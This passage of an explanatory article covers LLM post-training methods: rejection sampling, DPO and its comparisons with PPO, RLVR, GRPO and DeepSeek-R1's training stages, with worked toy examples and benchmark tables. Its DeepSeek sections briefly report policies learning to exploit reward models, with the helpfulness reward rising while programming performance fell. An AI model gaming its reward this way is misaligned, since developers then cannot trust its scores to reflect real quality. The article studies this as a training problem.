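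- RFT, from *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2023), samples solutions to maths problems and trains on correct ones that reach the answer in different ways.

RSO is the closest of these to von Neumann's method. It targets the optimum of the KL-penalised reward, which we can reach by keeping each sample with probability e^((r − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest reward. With β = 1, that is 5% for the toy answer A, 14% for B, 37% for C and 100% for D. Out of 1,000 draws, about 20 As, 41 Bs, 74 Cs and 100 Ds remain. They make up 9%, 17%, 31% and 43% of the samples kept, which are the optimal policy's probabilities. According to *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), RSO includes this step because the theory behind preference training assumes that the pairs come from the optimal policy, not the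 SFT model.

*Beyond Human Data* (2023) gives a general justification for the simpler methods. It treats a version of ReST as expectation-maximisation, a standard statistical procedure that alternates between two steps. The first gives more weight to samples that are more likely to earn a high reward, and the second fits the model to the weighted samples. In theory, alternating the two never reduces a lower bound on the objective. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the first step keeps only the correct answers.

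Checking answers against a key is easy and reliable, but it covers only the final answer. Yes-or-no questions were a problem for STaR because a guess is right half the time, so a lot of bad reasoning gets through. The method also needs a starting model that does better than chance, and GPT-2 couldn't improve this way even on arithmetic.

With a reward model as the filter, raising K soon brings only small gains. In Dong and colleagues' experiments, a 7-billion-parameter SFT model started with an average reward of 0.77 and reached 2.18 with K = 8, 2.25 with K = 16 and 2.33 with K = 32. They also prove that the advantage of the best of K samples over an average one grows no faster than the square root of log K. Further rounds therefore tend to raise the reward more than extra samples in one round.

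RAFT also needs less memory, because it loads only one model at a time, whereas PPO usually needs four: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value function. In the main comparison, RAFT reached a reward of 2.29 and PPO 2.08. However, PPO updated only a small set of added weights because full training ran out of memory, so the two methods weren't compared under equal conditions.

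Meta kept using rejection sampling for Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes sampling 10 to 30 answers per prompt, usually from the best model of the previous round, and adding the best answers to the SFT data. Models therefore write most of the "demonstrations" in such a dataset.

### Arguments for going beyond imitation

Many of the Llama 2 researchers at first preferred demonstrations, which provide a training signal for every token, and thought reinforcement learning was unstable. They changed their minds because reinforcement learning proved effective for its cost. Their main argument is that judging answers is easier than writing them. Annotators vary widely in writing skill, and a model trained with SFT learns to imitate their worst answers along with their best. Even the best annotators' skill limits what the model can learn by imitation, but people can often recognise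 an answer that is better than any they could write.

This is a strong argument against relying on human-written answers alone, but a much weaker one against SFT as a training method, because rejection sampling fine-tuning also learns from human judgements. The versions up to RLHF-V4 were trained with the ordinary SFT loss on answers that a reward model had selected. Part of the success that Touvron and colleagues credit to RLHF therefore came from imitating the model's own best answers.

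John Schulman, the OpenAI co-founder who led the work on PPO, argued in his April 2023 talk *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Progress and Challenges* that supervised learning is not enough to prevent hallucination, meaning confident false statements. The Decoder reported on the talk under its other title, "RL and Truthfulness - Towards TruthGPT". The writer of a demonstration can't tell whether the model knows the fact, so the example may teach the model to answer when it doesn't know. OpenAI had described the same difficulty for ChatGPT.

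A reward can treat the two cases differently. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one −3 and "I don't know" 0. A model that is right 90% of the time on a question averages 0.6 by answering, so training makes it answer more. A model that is right 30% of the time averages −1.8, so training moves it towards "I don't know". Answering scores better on average only when the model is right more than 75% of the time. The same reward works for both models, and nobody has to find out what either one knows.

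The scheme works only if something can tell true answers from false ones. Human labelers often can't, and OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's reinforcement learning had no source of truth. A reward model that gives higher scores to confident answers would teach the same bad habit as the demonstrations.

Filtered fine-tuning avoids training on facts that the model could never have produced, but it also rewards lucky guesses. If a model is right 5% of the time and draws 30 answers, there is a 79% chance that at least one is correct. That answer becomes a training example, with no record that the other attempts failed. This may be one reason that, as reported in *EpiCaR* (2026), STaR often improves accuracy but makes calibration much worse.

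Lucky guesses and other bad answers can show a model what to avoid, but SFT never uses them this way, with or without a filter. Lambert counts negative feedback among the main differences between SFT and RLHF. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) makes the same criticism of STaR and describes a successor, V-STaR, which trains a verifier as well as a generator and uses the wrong solutions. With Llama 2 models, V-STaR improved accuracy on common code and maths tests by 4% to 17%.

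### The case for SFT alone

SFT is cheaper and more stable than RLHF, and it has no reward model for the policy to exploit. If the base model already has the knowledge, these advantages might be reason enough to prefer it. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) summarises several later studies of what SFT changes inside a model, which partly support Zhou and colleagues. In these studies, fine-tuning mostly shifted the probabilities of stylistic tokens, and forcing new knowledge into the model at this stage made hallucination worse.

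The second finding also supports Schulman. He and the LIMA team would both advise against demonstrations full of facts that the model doesn't know. They differ on whether good formatting is enough. A model can learn an assistant's manner from 1,000 examples and still not learn when to decline to answer, because that decision depends on its accuracy, which the examples don't measure.

### The dispute by 2026

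Part of the disagreement was over what the superficial alignment hypothesis meant. Critics pointed out that performance on many tasks keeps rising with much more fine-tuning than LIMA had. This counts against the hypothesis only if its claim that "almost all" knowledge comes from pretraining rules out such gains, and Zhou and colleagues hadn't said what they meant by knowledge.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, proposed a measurable version. They define the complexity of a task T for a model with weights θ as the length of the shortest program that uses the model and scores at least δ:

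C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score of P with access to θ ≥ δ }

The program may contain a prompt, compressed training examples or a small set of extra weights, all of which count towards its length. The hypothesis is then that, for many hard tasks, a pretrained model makes this length very small. Nobody can compute the true minimum, so the researchers search for short programs and report the shortest they find.

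Some of these programs are very short. On GSM8K, the set of school maths problems from OpenAI's verifier experiment, the pretrained models scored between 3% and 30%. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model to 72%. A program of 151 kilobytes raised it to 78%, and much longer programs added little more. These scores support a limited form of LIMA's claim. They also explain the critics' results, because the last few points can require far more information than the first fifty.

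The same experiments show that heavier post-training does more than choose a format. For the pretrained 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3, the best program was several gigabytes long and reached 58% on GSM8K. The developers' fully post-trained version reached 83% with programs that could be very short. Some of this difference may come from the post-training data, which included GSM8K training examples.

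A short program may also be hard to find. Vergara-Browne and colleagues count only the length of the finished program, not the work of finding it. A developer might need a million comparisons to find a change to the model that fits in a few kilobytes. RLHF could therefore still be necessary even if the hypothesis is true in this form.

The field has mostly sided with Llama 2 on the practical question. In the September 2026 edition of his textbook, Lambert recalls that many papers after ChatGPT presented limited SFT as an approximate substitute for RLHF. In his judgement, later work repeatedly showed that developers who want the best performance can't easily do without RLHF or related methods, even though they cost more. He says RLHF also generalises far better across domains than SFT. He describes much of what it teaches as style, but he doesn't consider style superficial, because the way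 a model presents information affects how well people learn from it.

LIMA's advice about data has held up better than its case against further training. Llama 2's researchers also found that a few thousand high-quality examples worked better than millions of lower-quality ones, and they used SFT throughout. But they disagreed with the LIMA team about the best source of examples. After the first round, they used the model's own responses, selected by a reward model.

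## Direct preference optimization and the open models that used it

PPO, the last step in training Llama 2-Chat, needed a reward model and a loop that kept generating and scoring new answers. In May 2023, two months before Meta published Llama 2, Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* how to do without both. They started from the same KL-penalised reward that PPO maximises and rearranged it until only the policy, the reference model and a set of comparisons remained. Their method, DPO, trains the policy on pairs of answers with almost the same loss normally used to train a reward model.

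### From the penalised reward to a loss on pairs

For a prompt x, the objective is to maximise the average, over the policy's own answers, of

r(x, y) − β · log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Ziegler and colleagues had already given the policy that does this best. With its constant written out, it is

π\*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) over all possible answers, and it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

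r(x, y) = β · log [π\*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β · log Z(x)

This also shows why π\* is the optimum. If we put this expression for r back into the objective, the average becomes

β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first part doesn't depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the only optimal policy.

For the toy prompt at β = 1, the numbers are as follows.

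| Answer | π_ref | Reward | π_ref · e^r | Optimum π\* | log (π\* / π_ref) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0 | 0.400 | 0.085 | −1.548 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.173 | −0.548 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1.478 | 0.314 | 0.452 |
| D | 0.1 | 3 | 2.009 | 0.427 | 1.452 |

The fourth column sums to Z, which is 4.702. This optimum is the policy that earned about the same average reward as best-of-4 but had a smaller KL divergence.

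The formula alone doesn't produce a usable model, because computing Z requires summing over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens. Earlier developers used PPO to approach the optimum without computing Z.

DPO removes Z from the problem. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same β · log Z(x), so it cancels:

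P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(β · log [π\*(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x)] − β · log [π\*(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x)])

In the table, the last column gives 1.452 for D and −1.548 for A. Both are 1.548 below the true rewards, but their difference is exactly 3, the true gap. The optimal policy and the reference model together are therefore enough to predict which answer people will prefer.

Nobody has the optimal policy, so DPO puts the policy in training, π, in its place and adjusts it until it predicts the comparisons well:

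L = −log σ(β · log [π(y_chosen | x) / π_ref(y_chosen | x)] − β · log [π(y_rejected | x) / π_ref(y_rejected | x)])

Researchers call β · log (π / π_ref) the implicit reward. The paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", refers to it. Lambert says people often miss this and think DPO trains a policy without a reward.

### What each comparison does to the model

For each pair, training moves the model's weights in the direction

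β · σ(r̂_rejected − r̂_chosen) · [∇ log π(y_chosen | x) − ∇ log π(y_rejected | x)]

where r̂ is the implicit reward and ∇ is the direction in which a quantity rises fastest. The bracket makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. The factor in front is close to 1 when the model strongly favours the wrong answer, and close to 0 when it already ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin.

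At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, every implicit reward is zero and the factor is 0.5. If the policy is again four adjustable numbers, as in the PPO example, one step of size 1 on the judgement that D is better than A raises the probability of D from 0.10 to 0.18 and lowers that of A from 0.40 to 0.27. The probabilities of B and C also rise by about 10%, to 0.33 and 0.22, although no comparison included either of them.

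Training settles when the pushes from opposing judgements cancel. People choose D over A about 953 times in 1,000, and at the optimum each of those comparisons has a factor of 0.047. The other 47 comparisons, in which people choose A, each have a factor of 0.953, so the total push is the same in both directions.

If people judge each pair only once, the data contains no contrary judgement to stop the gap between the two responses' implicit rewards from growing. The loss for a pair falls from 0.049 at a gap of 3 to 0.002 at a gap of 6, so training can keep widening the gap whatever the value of β. Lambert describes two variants that address this kind of overfitting. Conservative DPO assumes that some share of the labels is wrong. If that share is 10%, the loss is lowest when the model predicts the recorded choice with 90% probability, which corresponds to a gap of 2.2. Identity preference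 optimization (IPO) softens the target differently and drops the Bradley-Terry formula.

DPO also treats slight and strong preferences the same way. A variant with an offset requires a minimum gap between the implicit rewards of the two answers, much like the margin in Llama 2's reward model, but labelers then have to record how strong each preference is.

### From a paper to Zephyr and Tülu 2

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models with up to 6 billion parameters. On the Reddit summarization task that OpenAI had used in 2020, GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries better than the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. When people compared the two directly, they chose DPO's summaries 58% of the time. These are small leads on a short task, but DPO was much easier to run.

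Adoption still took months. Lambert recalls no clearly influential DPO model until October 2023, when Zephyr-Beta came out, followed by Tülu 2. He worked on both and says they depended on finding a lower learning rate, so that each training step changed the model less. Christopher Manning, one of DPO's inventors, thanked him for "saving DPO".

One plausible reason for the sensitivity is that DPO sums log-probabilities over a whole answer. If a step lowers each token's log-probability by only 0.01, a 300-token answer loses 3 nats, so its probability falls to about a twentieth of what it was. The loss can look good while the model gets worse at writing in general.

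The breakthrough also depended on cheap data. Lambert estimated that human comparisons on a useful scale cost between $100,000 and $1 million, which open projects couldn't afford. UltraFeedback, the dataset used instead, replaced human labelers with a strong language model that rated other models' answers. Anthropic had already used AI comparisons for harmlessness, but UltraFeedback covered ordinary requests and was open to everyone. A year later, Lambert still considered it arguably the best dataset for open preference training.

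DPO also suited groups with few machines because it needs two models, while PPO usually needs four. The reference model never changes, so developers can compute its log-probabilities for the whole dataset in advance and then unload it, which Lambert says halves peak memory use. The loss can also be written in a few lines of code.

### Llama 3 drops PPO

Meta also switched to DPO, at a much larger scale. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of post-training for models with up to 405 billion parameters. In each round, the researchers collected new comparisons, retrained the reward model and ran SFT on the highest-scoring samples, as Meta had done for Llama 2. But they ended each round with DPO, mainly on the newest comparisons.

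The reward model therefore remained, but only as a filter for SFT data. DPO learned from the comparisons directly.

Meta also tried PPO. It found that DPO required less compute for large models and performed better, especially on IFEval, a benchmark that uses a program to check whether a model has followed instructions such as a word limit. This evidence is useful because Meta had made PPO work a year earlier, but it isn't a controlled comparison. Meta also used DPO under favourable conditions, because its preference comparisons came from recent versions of the model being trained.

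### DPO against PPO on the same data

Academic researchers compared DPO and PPO more carefully that year. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) began by asking why the most successful products, such as ChatGPT and Claude, used PPO when DPO often had the best results on academic benchmarks.

They tested both methods on two dialogue datasets and two sets of programming problems. They also tested an iterated version of DPO, which samples new answers from the current model, labels them with a reward model or a program, and trains again. The dialogue models had 7 billion parameters, and the code models in this table had 34 billion.

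| Task and measure | SFT | DPO | Iterated DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2022 comparisons, score from a separate reward model | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| SafeRLHF, share of safe answers | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| APPS, easiest problems solved in five attempts | 38.6% | Not tested | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| CodeContests, problems solved with ten submissions | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

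On Anthropic's data, with GPT-4 as the judge, PPO's answers beat DPO's in 42% of comparisons, lost in 30% and tied in the rest. Against iterated DPO, PPO won 36% and lost 28%. On SafeRLHF, the dataset's own scoring model rated iterated DPO as safe as PPO but clearly less helpful.

The code results strongly favor PPO, but PPO also had a better training signal. On APPS, it received a reward of 10 if a program the model had just written passed every test, and 0 otherwise. On CodeContests, ordinary DPO learned from correct and incorrect programs supplied with the dataset. The methods therefore differed both in algorithm and in whether they learned from new or existing programs. Iterated DPO is a fairer comparison because it also used test results on the model's own programs, and it still did worse than SFT.

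DPO's score of zero on CodeContests needs a different explanation, probably that the training run damaged the model. The SFT model solved 15.2% of the problems, but after one pass of DPO it wrote meaningless fragments. The score is therefore weak evidence of what a well-tuned DPO run could achieve. Xu and colleagues varied the training settings for PPO, but their main DPO experiments varied the starting model and the data.

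PPO's results depended heavily on tuning. With batches of 64 answers, it reduced the share of easy APPS problems solved from 38.6% to 18.0%. Rescaling the advantages to a standard range brought the score back to 38.1%, larger batches raised it to 42.3%, and slowly updating the reference model raised it to 44.4%. Even after tuning, PPO didn't help the smallest code model, with 7 billion parameters, which solved 29.4% after PPO and 30.0% after SFT.

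Ivison, Wang and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington ran a broader test in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024). They started every run from the same SFT model, the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2, and used the same comparisons for both methods. The scores below are averages over 11 benchmarks. The SFT model averaged 56.8 and scored 91.8 on safety.

| Source of the comparisons | DPO, average | PPO, average | DPO, safety | PPO, safety |
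|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 92.0 | 92.6 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 | 67.3 | 79.4 |
| Anthropic's 2022 comparisons | 57.8 | 57.9 | 93.4 | 92.8 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | 93.3 | 92.6 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | 91.9 | 91.8 |

PPO outperformed DPO on all five datasets, by 0.7 points on average. It led by 2.9 points in coding, where it was ahead on every dataset, and by 1.3 in reasoning, but trailed by 2.5 in truthfulness. Nearly all of its average lead of 2.3 points in safety comes from one dataset, collected from Chatbot Arena, a website where volunteers vote between anonymous models. Training on those votes made both models much less safe, but the drop was smaller with PPO.

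Models trained with PPO were also far more likely to work through maths problems step by step without being shown how. Ivison and colleagues suggest that this explains some of the gain in reasoning.

The choice of data mattered much more than the choice of algorithm. When the researchers ran DPO on 14 datasets, average scores ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. UltraFeedback scored highest, particularly when they averaged its separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness instead of using one overall score. The best datasets improved instruction following and truthfulness by more than 8 points, but none changed factual knowledge scores by more than about a point.

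PPO evidently could not turn most of the improvement in its reward model into a better policy. Replacing the 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one increased best-of-n's gain over the SFT model from 5.8 points to 10.3. Training PPO against the larger reward model raised accuracy on GSM8K's maths problems from 53% to 58%, but raised the average over all benchmarks only from 62.2 to 62.8.

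These two comparisons support a modest advantage for PPO on general chat and a larger one on code that a program can check. They don't contradict Meta's choice of DPO, because a lead of 0.7 points may not justify the cost of PPO at 405 billion parameters, and Meta's repeated rounds of new preference data reduced DPO's disadvantage.

### Comparisons that don't match the model

Basic DPO has that handicap because it learns from a fixed set of answers generated by other models or older versions, while PPO scores answers from the current policy. Xu and colleagues argue that this leaves DPO poorly constrained. They prove that any policy PPO can find from a set of comparisons also minimises DPO's loss, but that other policies, including bad ones, minimise it too.

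Their example has three answers, and the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The data contains a single comparison, in which the first answer beats the second. DPO's loss is at its lowest whenever the second answer has zero probability, so a policy that gives the first answer 0.1 and the third 0.9 has the same loss as one that always gives the first. PPO's KL penalty rules out the third answer.

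The example is extreme, since no real language model gives an answer a probability of exactly zero. The researchers also trained small networks on eight prompts with eight possible answers each. For one answer that was missing from the comparisons, DPO raised the probability from 0.11 to 0.23, as happened with B and C in the toy step above. PPO can correct such a drift because its penalty applies to whatever the policy produces, but DPO's loss only includes the answers in the data.

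The usual reply is to fix the data. Xu and colleagues first used SafeRLHF to run DPO on a model fine-tuned on an unrelated instruction dataset, and only 55.4% of its answers were safe. Running SFT on the dataset's safe answers before DPO raised this to 71.8%, because the model then started closer to the answers in the preference data. Removing pairs in which both answers were unsafe raised it to 80.8%. Iterated DPO on the model's own answers reached 99.9%.

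Several later methods collect new preference data during training. Online DPO samples new pairs from the current model, and D2PO uses a reward model to label new answers. These methods improve DPO but lose some of its simplicity, because developers again have to generate answers in a loop and find something to judge them.

DPO may not always need fresh answers from the model being trained. According to Lambert, work around Tülu 3 in late 2024 found that some of the answers should come from that model. But in 2025, the teams behind two other open models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, independently used answers from Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 as the chosen ones and answers from its 0.6-billion-parameter version as the rejected ones. This approach rests on an idea called delta learning, which holds that the difference in quality within a pair matters more than which model wrote the answers.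 That would explain why DPO can work on old data, but it doesn't show that old data works as well as fresh data.

### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

DPO's loss depends only on the difference between the two implicit rewards. Suppose training on a comparison of D with A at β = 1 produces one of these two policies.

| | Probability of A | Probability of D | Probability of B or C | Loss for "D over A" |
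|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Policy 1 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.05 |
| Policy 2 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.05 |

Policy 2 gives the preferred answer half its original probability, yet its loss is the same. With four independent numbers, a DPO step on this pair would never lower D. In a real network, the two answers share weights and often much of their text, so lowering one answer's probability can also lower the other's. Lambert reports that DPO typically lowers both probabilities and lowers the rejected answer's more. The lost probability has to go to other text, which nobody may have judged. He considers this one possible reason online methods do better.

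To stop the chosen answer's probability from falling, Meta's researchers added the ordinary SFT loss on that answer to Llama 3's DPO training, with a weight of 0.2. They also excluded formatting tokens that appear in both answers from the DPO loss, which would otherwise push the same token's probability up and down at once. Other variants, such as Cal-DPO and AlphaPO, change the optimisation or the shape of the implicit reward.

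The fall isn't always harmful. A long answer is only one of many good ways to respond, so a model could improve while becoming less likely to produce that exact wording. The loss doesn't show whether this is happening or the model is moving towards nonsense, so developers also need to read samples or run benchmarks during training. Lambert says the practical effect is still not well understood.

### Longer answers

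DPO's critics also point out that it tends to make answers longer. Part of this comes from the formula, because the implicit reward is a sum over tokens:

r̂(x, y) = β · Σ log [π(token) / π_ref(token)]

Suppose the chosen answer has 300 tokens, the rejected one has 100, and β = 0.1. If the model raises the log-probability of every token in both answers by 0.02, the longer answer gains an implicit reward of 0.6 and the shorter one gains 0.2. The loss falls from 0.69 to 0.51 even though the model has learned nothing about why people preferred the first answer. Where chosen answers are usually longer, training can easily lower the loss this way.

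SimPO, a 2024 variant, averages the log-probabilities instead of adding them. In the example, both answers would then gain the same amount and the loss wouldn't change. SimPO also drops the reference model, which saves memory but removes the term that ties the policy to its starting point. Lambert warns in his accompanying exercises that losses without a reference model are more sensitive to the learning rate. Other researchers keep the reference model and normalise DPO's loss for length.

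None of this corrects a preference for length in the comparisons. GPT-4 and similar judges are known to favour long answers and answers that resemble their own, so a dataset with AI labels may reward both. The length problem is not specific to DPO, since OpenAI's PPO-trained summarization models and ChatGPT had it too.

### DPO in 2026

In the September 2026 edition of his textbook, Lambert writes that leading models still use DPO and related methods extensively. He recommends that most people begin preference training with AI-generated comparisons and DPO, because they can change the data and see the result quickly. He thinks the starting model and the data matter far more than the choice of DPO variant, which fits Ivison and colleagues' results.

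DPO is now usually one stage of a longer process. In the recipe introduced with Tülu 3, which developers have also applied to OLMo 2 and SmolLM models, preference training comes after SFT and before reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Lambert says this stage makes a model much better at conversation and also improves skills such as mathematics and coding.

He agrees that reinforcement learning can reach slightly better results than DPO, and he expects the gap to last. DPO's main advantage was that developers didn't have to build the infrastructure for reinforcement learning, but those who train reasoning models now need it anyway. Once they have it, using it for human preferences too takes much less work than it would have in 2023.

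## DeepSeek-R1 and rejection sampling between rounds of reinforcement learning

In many open pipelines, the stage after DPO is reinforcement learning in which a program, rather than a reward model, checks the answers. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, named this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) and made it the last stage, after SFT and DPO. Two months later, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), Guo, Yang and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek used the same kind of reward in a different order. They started with reinforcement learning on a base model, filtered the resulting model's answers, and used the ones they kept for SFT before running reinforcement learning again.

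### Rewards from a program

RLVR keeps the KL-penalised objective of RLHF but replaces the reward model's score with

v(x, y) = α if the answer is correct, and 0 otherwise

Lambert and colleagues set α to 10. They collected 29,946 prompts, half of them maths problems with known answers and half instructions with a constraint that a program can test, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. They then ran PPO on a model already trained with SFT on about 940,000 prompts and then with DPO. These are the scores of the 8-billion-parameter version after each stage.

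| Test | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat, judged by a model) | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 |
| Safety | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |
| Average of 12 tests | 60.6 | 64.7 | 65.1 |

Most of the gain came from DPO. RLVR mainly helped on the three tests whose training questions it had used, and it hardly changed the average. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the average didn't change at all. The benefit was clearer for the 405-billion-parameter model, where DPO had lowered the MATH score from 63.4 to 59.9 and RLVR raised it to 67.3. Although the dataset was small, RLVR took 65 hours on eight GPUs for the smallest model, compared with 10 hours for DPO.

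Checking answers with a program doesn't prevent overoptimization either. When the researchers lowered β and let the policy move further from its starting point, its average score across all the tests usually fell. They also tried adding a reward model's score to the program's score, but the results were noisier and worse than with the program alone.

With α = 10 and β = 0.05, the values for the smallest model, the optimal policy for this reward raises the probability of a correct answer relative to a wrong one by a factor of e²⁰⁰. It therefore gives wrong answers almost no probability and keeps the correct ones in their original proportions, just as a filter that keeps every correct sample does. The researchers stopped training long before reaching this optimum.

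### GRPO

PPO also needs a value function, the second network that predicts the reward. DeepSeek's researchers had introduced an algorithm in 2024 that does without one, called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It draws a group of answers to the same prompt and scores each against the others:

advantage of answer i = (rᵢ − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

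The rest is PPO's clipped objective, computed with this advantage. Suppose four draws for the toy prompt are A, B, A and C, with rewards of 0, 1, 0 and 2. Their average is 0.75 and their standard deviation is 0.83, so each A gets an advantage of −0.90, B gets 0.30 and C gets 1.51. In the earlier PPO example, B's advantage was zero because its reward equalled the policy's true average of 1.0. Here B's advantage is positive because the group's average happened to fall below the true average. Larger groups tend to have averages closer to the true one, and DeepSeek used 16 answers per question.

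With rewards of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the advantages depend only on p, the share of correct answers in the group. A correct answer gets √((1 − p)/p) and a wrong one gets −√(p/(1 − p)). In a group of 16, a correct answer gets 3.87 if it is the only one and 0.26 if it is one of 15, so GRPO weights rare successes and rare failures most heavily. If all the answers are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the question affects training only through the KL penalty.

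Dropping the value function saves memory, since it is usually about as large as the policy. Guo and colleagues add that the value function has to predict the final reward from a partial answer, which is nearly impossible when a model reasons at length, because the model may later discard what it has written.

GRPO also moves the KL penalty. InstructGPT's PPO subtracted it from the reward at each token, which adds up over a long answer and may discourage length. GRPO puts an estimate of the KL divergence directly into the loss:

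π_ref/π − log(π_ref/π) − 1

For the toy policy with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, this comes to 1.61 for A, 0.10 for B, 0.07 for C and 0.64 for D. The average over the policy's own answers is 0.46 nats, which is the true KL divergence. The older penalty, log(π/π_ref), has the same average but is negative for A and B.

GRPO is easier to run than PPO, though not clearly better. DeepSeek compared the two on the MATH problems with a 16-billion-parameter model. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO when λ, the setting that controls how PPO spreads credit over an answer's tokens, was at a common default of 0.95. With λ at 1.0, PPO nearly matched GRPO.

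### R1-Zero: no SFT at all

DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them used for each token. The researchers suspected that SFT would limit the model, because solutions written by people often leave out the checking and backtracking that led to them. They therefore trained the first model, R1-Zero, with GRPO alone. They used a short template to instruct it to reason first and then answer, with markers around each part. The model earned one reward for a correct final answer and another for using the markers. The researchers avoided reward models for R1-Zero because they had seen policies exploit them in long training runs.

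Training took 10,400 steps. At each step, the model generated 16 answers to each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million answers. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. A majority vote among 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. The answers grew much longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. "Wait" was almost absent early on and became frequent only after step 8,000. Part of the late improvement came from a change at step 8,200, when the researchers doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens and accuracy jumped.

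R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used no demonstrations of reasoning, but its base model had been pretrained on a lot of mathematics and code, and on some web pages containing answers written by OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues say this exposure lets the base model produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning can then pick out the good ones. This is close to the view that fine-tuning unlocks abilities a model already has, although R1-Zero's training used far more samples than InstructGPT's 256,000.

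R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, and its final answers often came with no explanation. It was also weak at writing and open questions, which its training had not covered.

### From R1-Zero to R1

DeepSeek repaired these faults in four stages.

1. **A small supervised start.** The researchers collected thousands of reasoning prompts, sampled several answers to each from R1-Zero and kept those that were correct and readable. Annotators rewrote some of them in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same way, and people checked the results. The researchers then ran SFT on DeepSeek-V3-Base.
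2. **Reinforcement learning.** They used GRPO again, with an extra reward for the share of words in the right language. In a test on a smaller model, this extra reward kept the language consistent and slightly lowered coding scores.
3. **Rejection sampling and SFT.** They sampled several answers per prompt from the stage 2 model and kept only correct ones, without mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code in the reasoning. Where a simple rule couldn't judge an answer, DeepSeek-V3, the company's existing chat model, compared it with a reference answer. This gave about 600,000 examples. Another 200,000 or so covered writing, factual questions, translation and other tasks, partly reused from DeepSeek-V3's own SFT data.
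4. **Reinforcement learning on everything.** The last round combined the checkable rewards with reward models for helpfulness and safety.

DeepSeek-R1's training starts with supervised fine-tuning, as InstructGPT's does, but the examples began as the output of a model trained with reinforcement learning. This stage was in effect a small first round of rejection sampling. The researchers say they added it mainly to improve the product, since users prefer reasoning written in the first person. They also warn that this style may lead users to trust the model more than they should, and that it reflects the researchers' engineering, not human-like intelligence.

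In stage 3 the researchers started again from DeepSeek-V3-Base instead of continuing from the stage 2 model that had produced the answers. The stage 2 model therefore influenced the final model only through 600,000 filtered samples. One plausible advantage is that habits the filter removes, such as switching languages, don't carry over.

The researchers trained the stage 4 helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers, using DeepSeek-V3's preferences in place of people's. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair four times, with the order shuffled, and the researchers kept only clear preferences and balanced the lengths of chosen and rejected answers. The policy still learned to exploit the reward model. In one run, the helpfulness reward kept rising while performance on programming contests fell, so the researchers used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps.

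### What each stage repaired

| Test | R1-Zero | 1. Supervised start | 2. Reinforcement learning | 3. SFT on filtered answers | 4. Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| Codeforces rating (programming contests) | 1,444 | 1,534 | 1,687 | 1,746 | 2,029 |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
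| IFEval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

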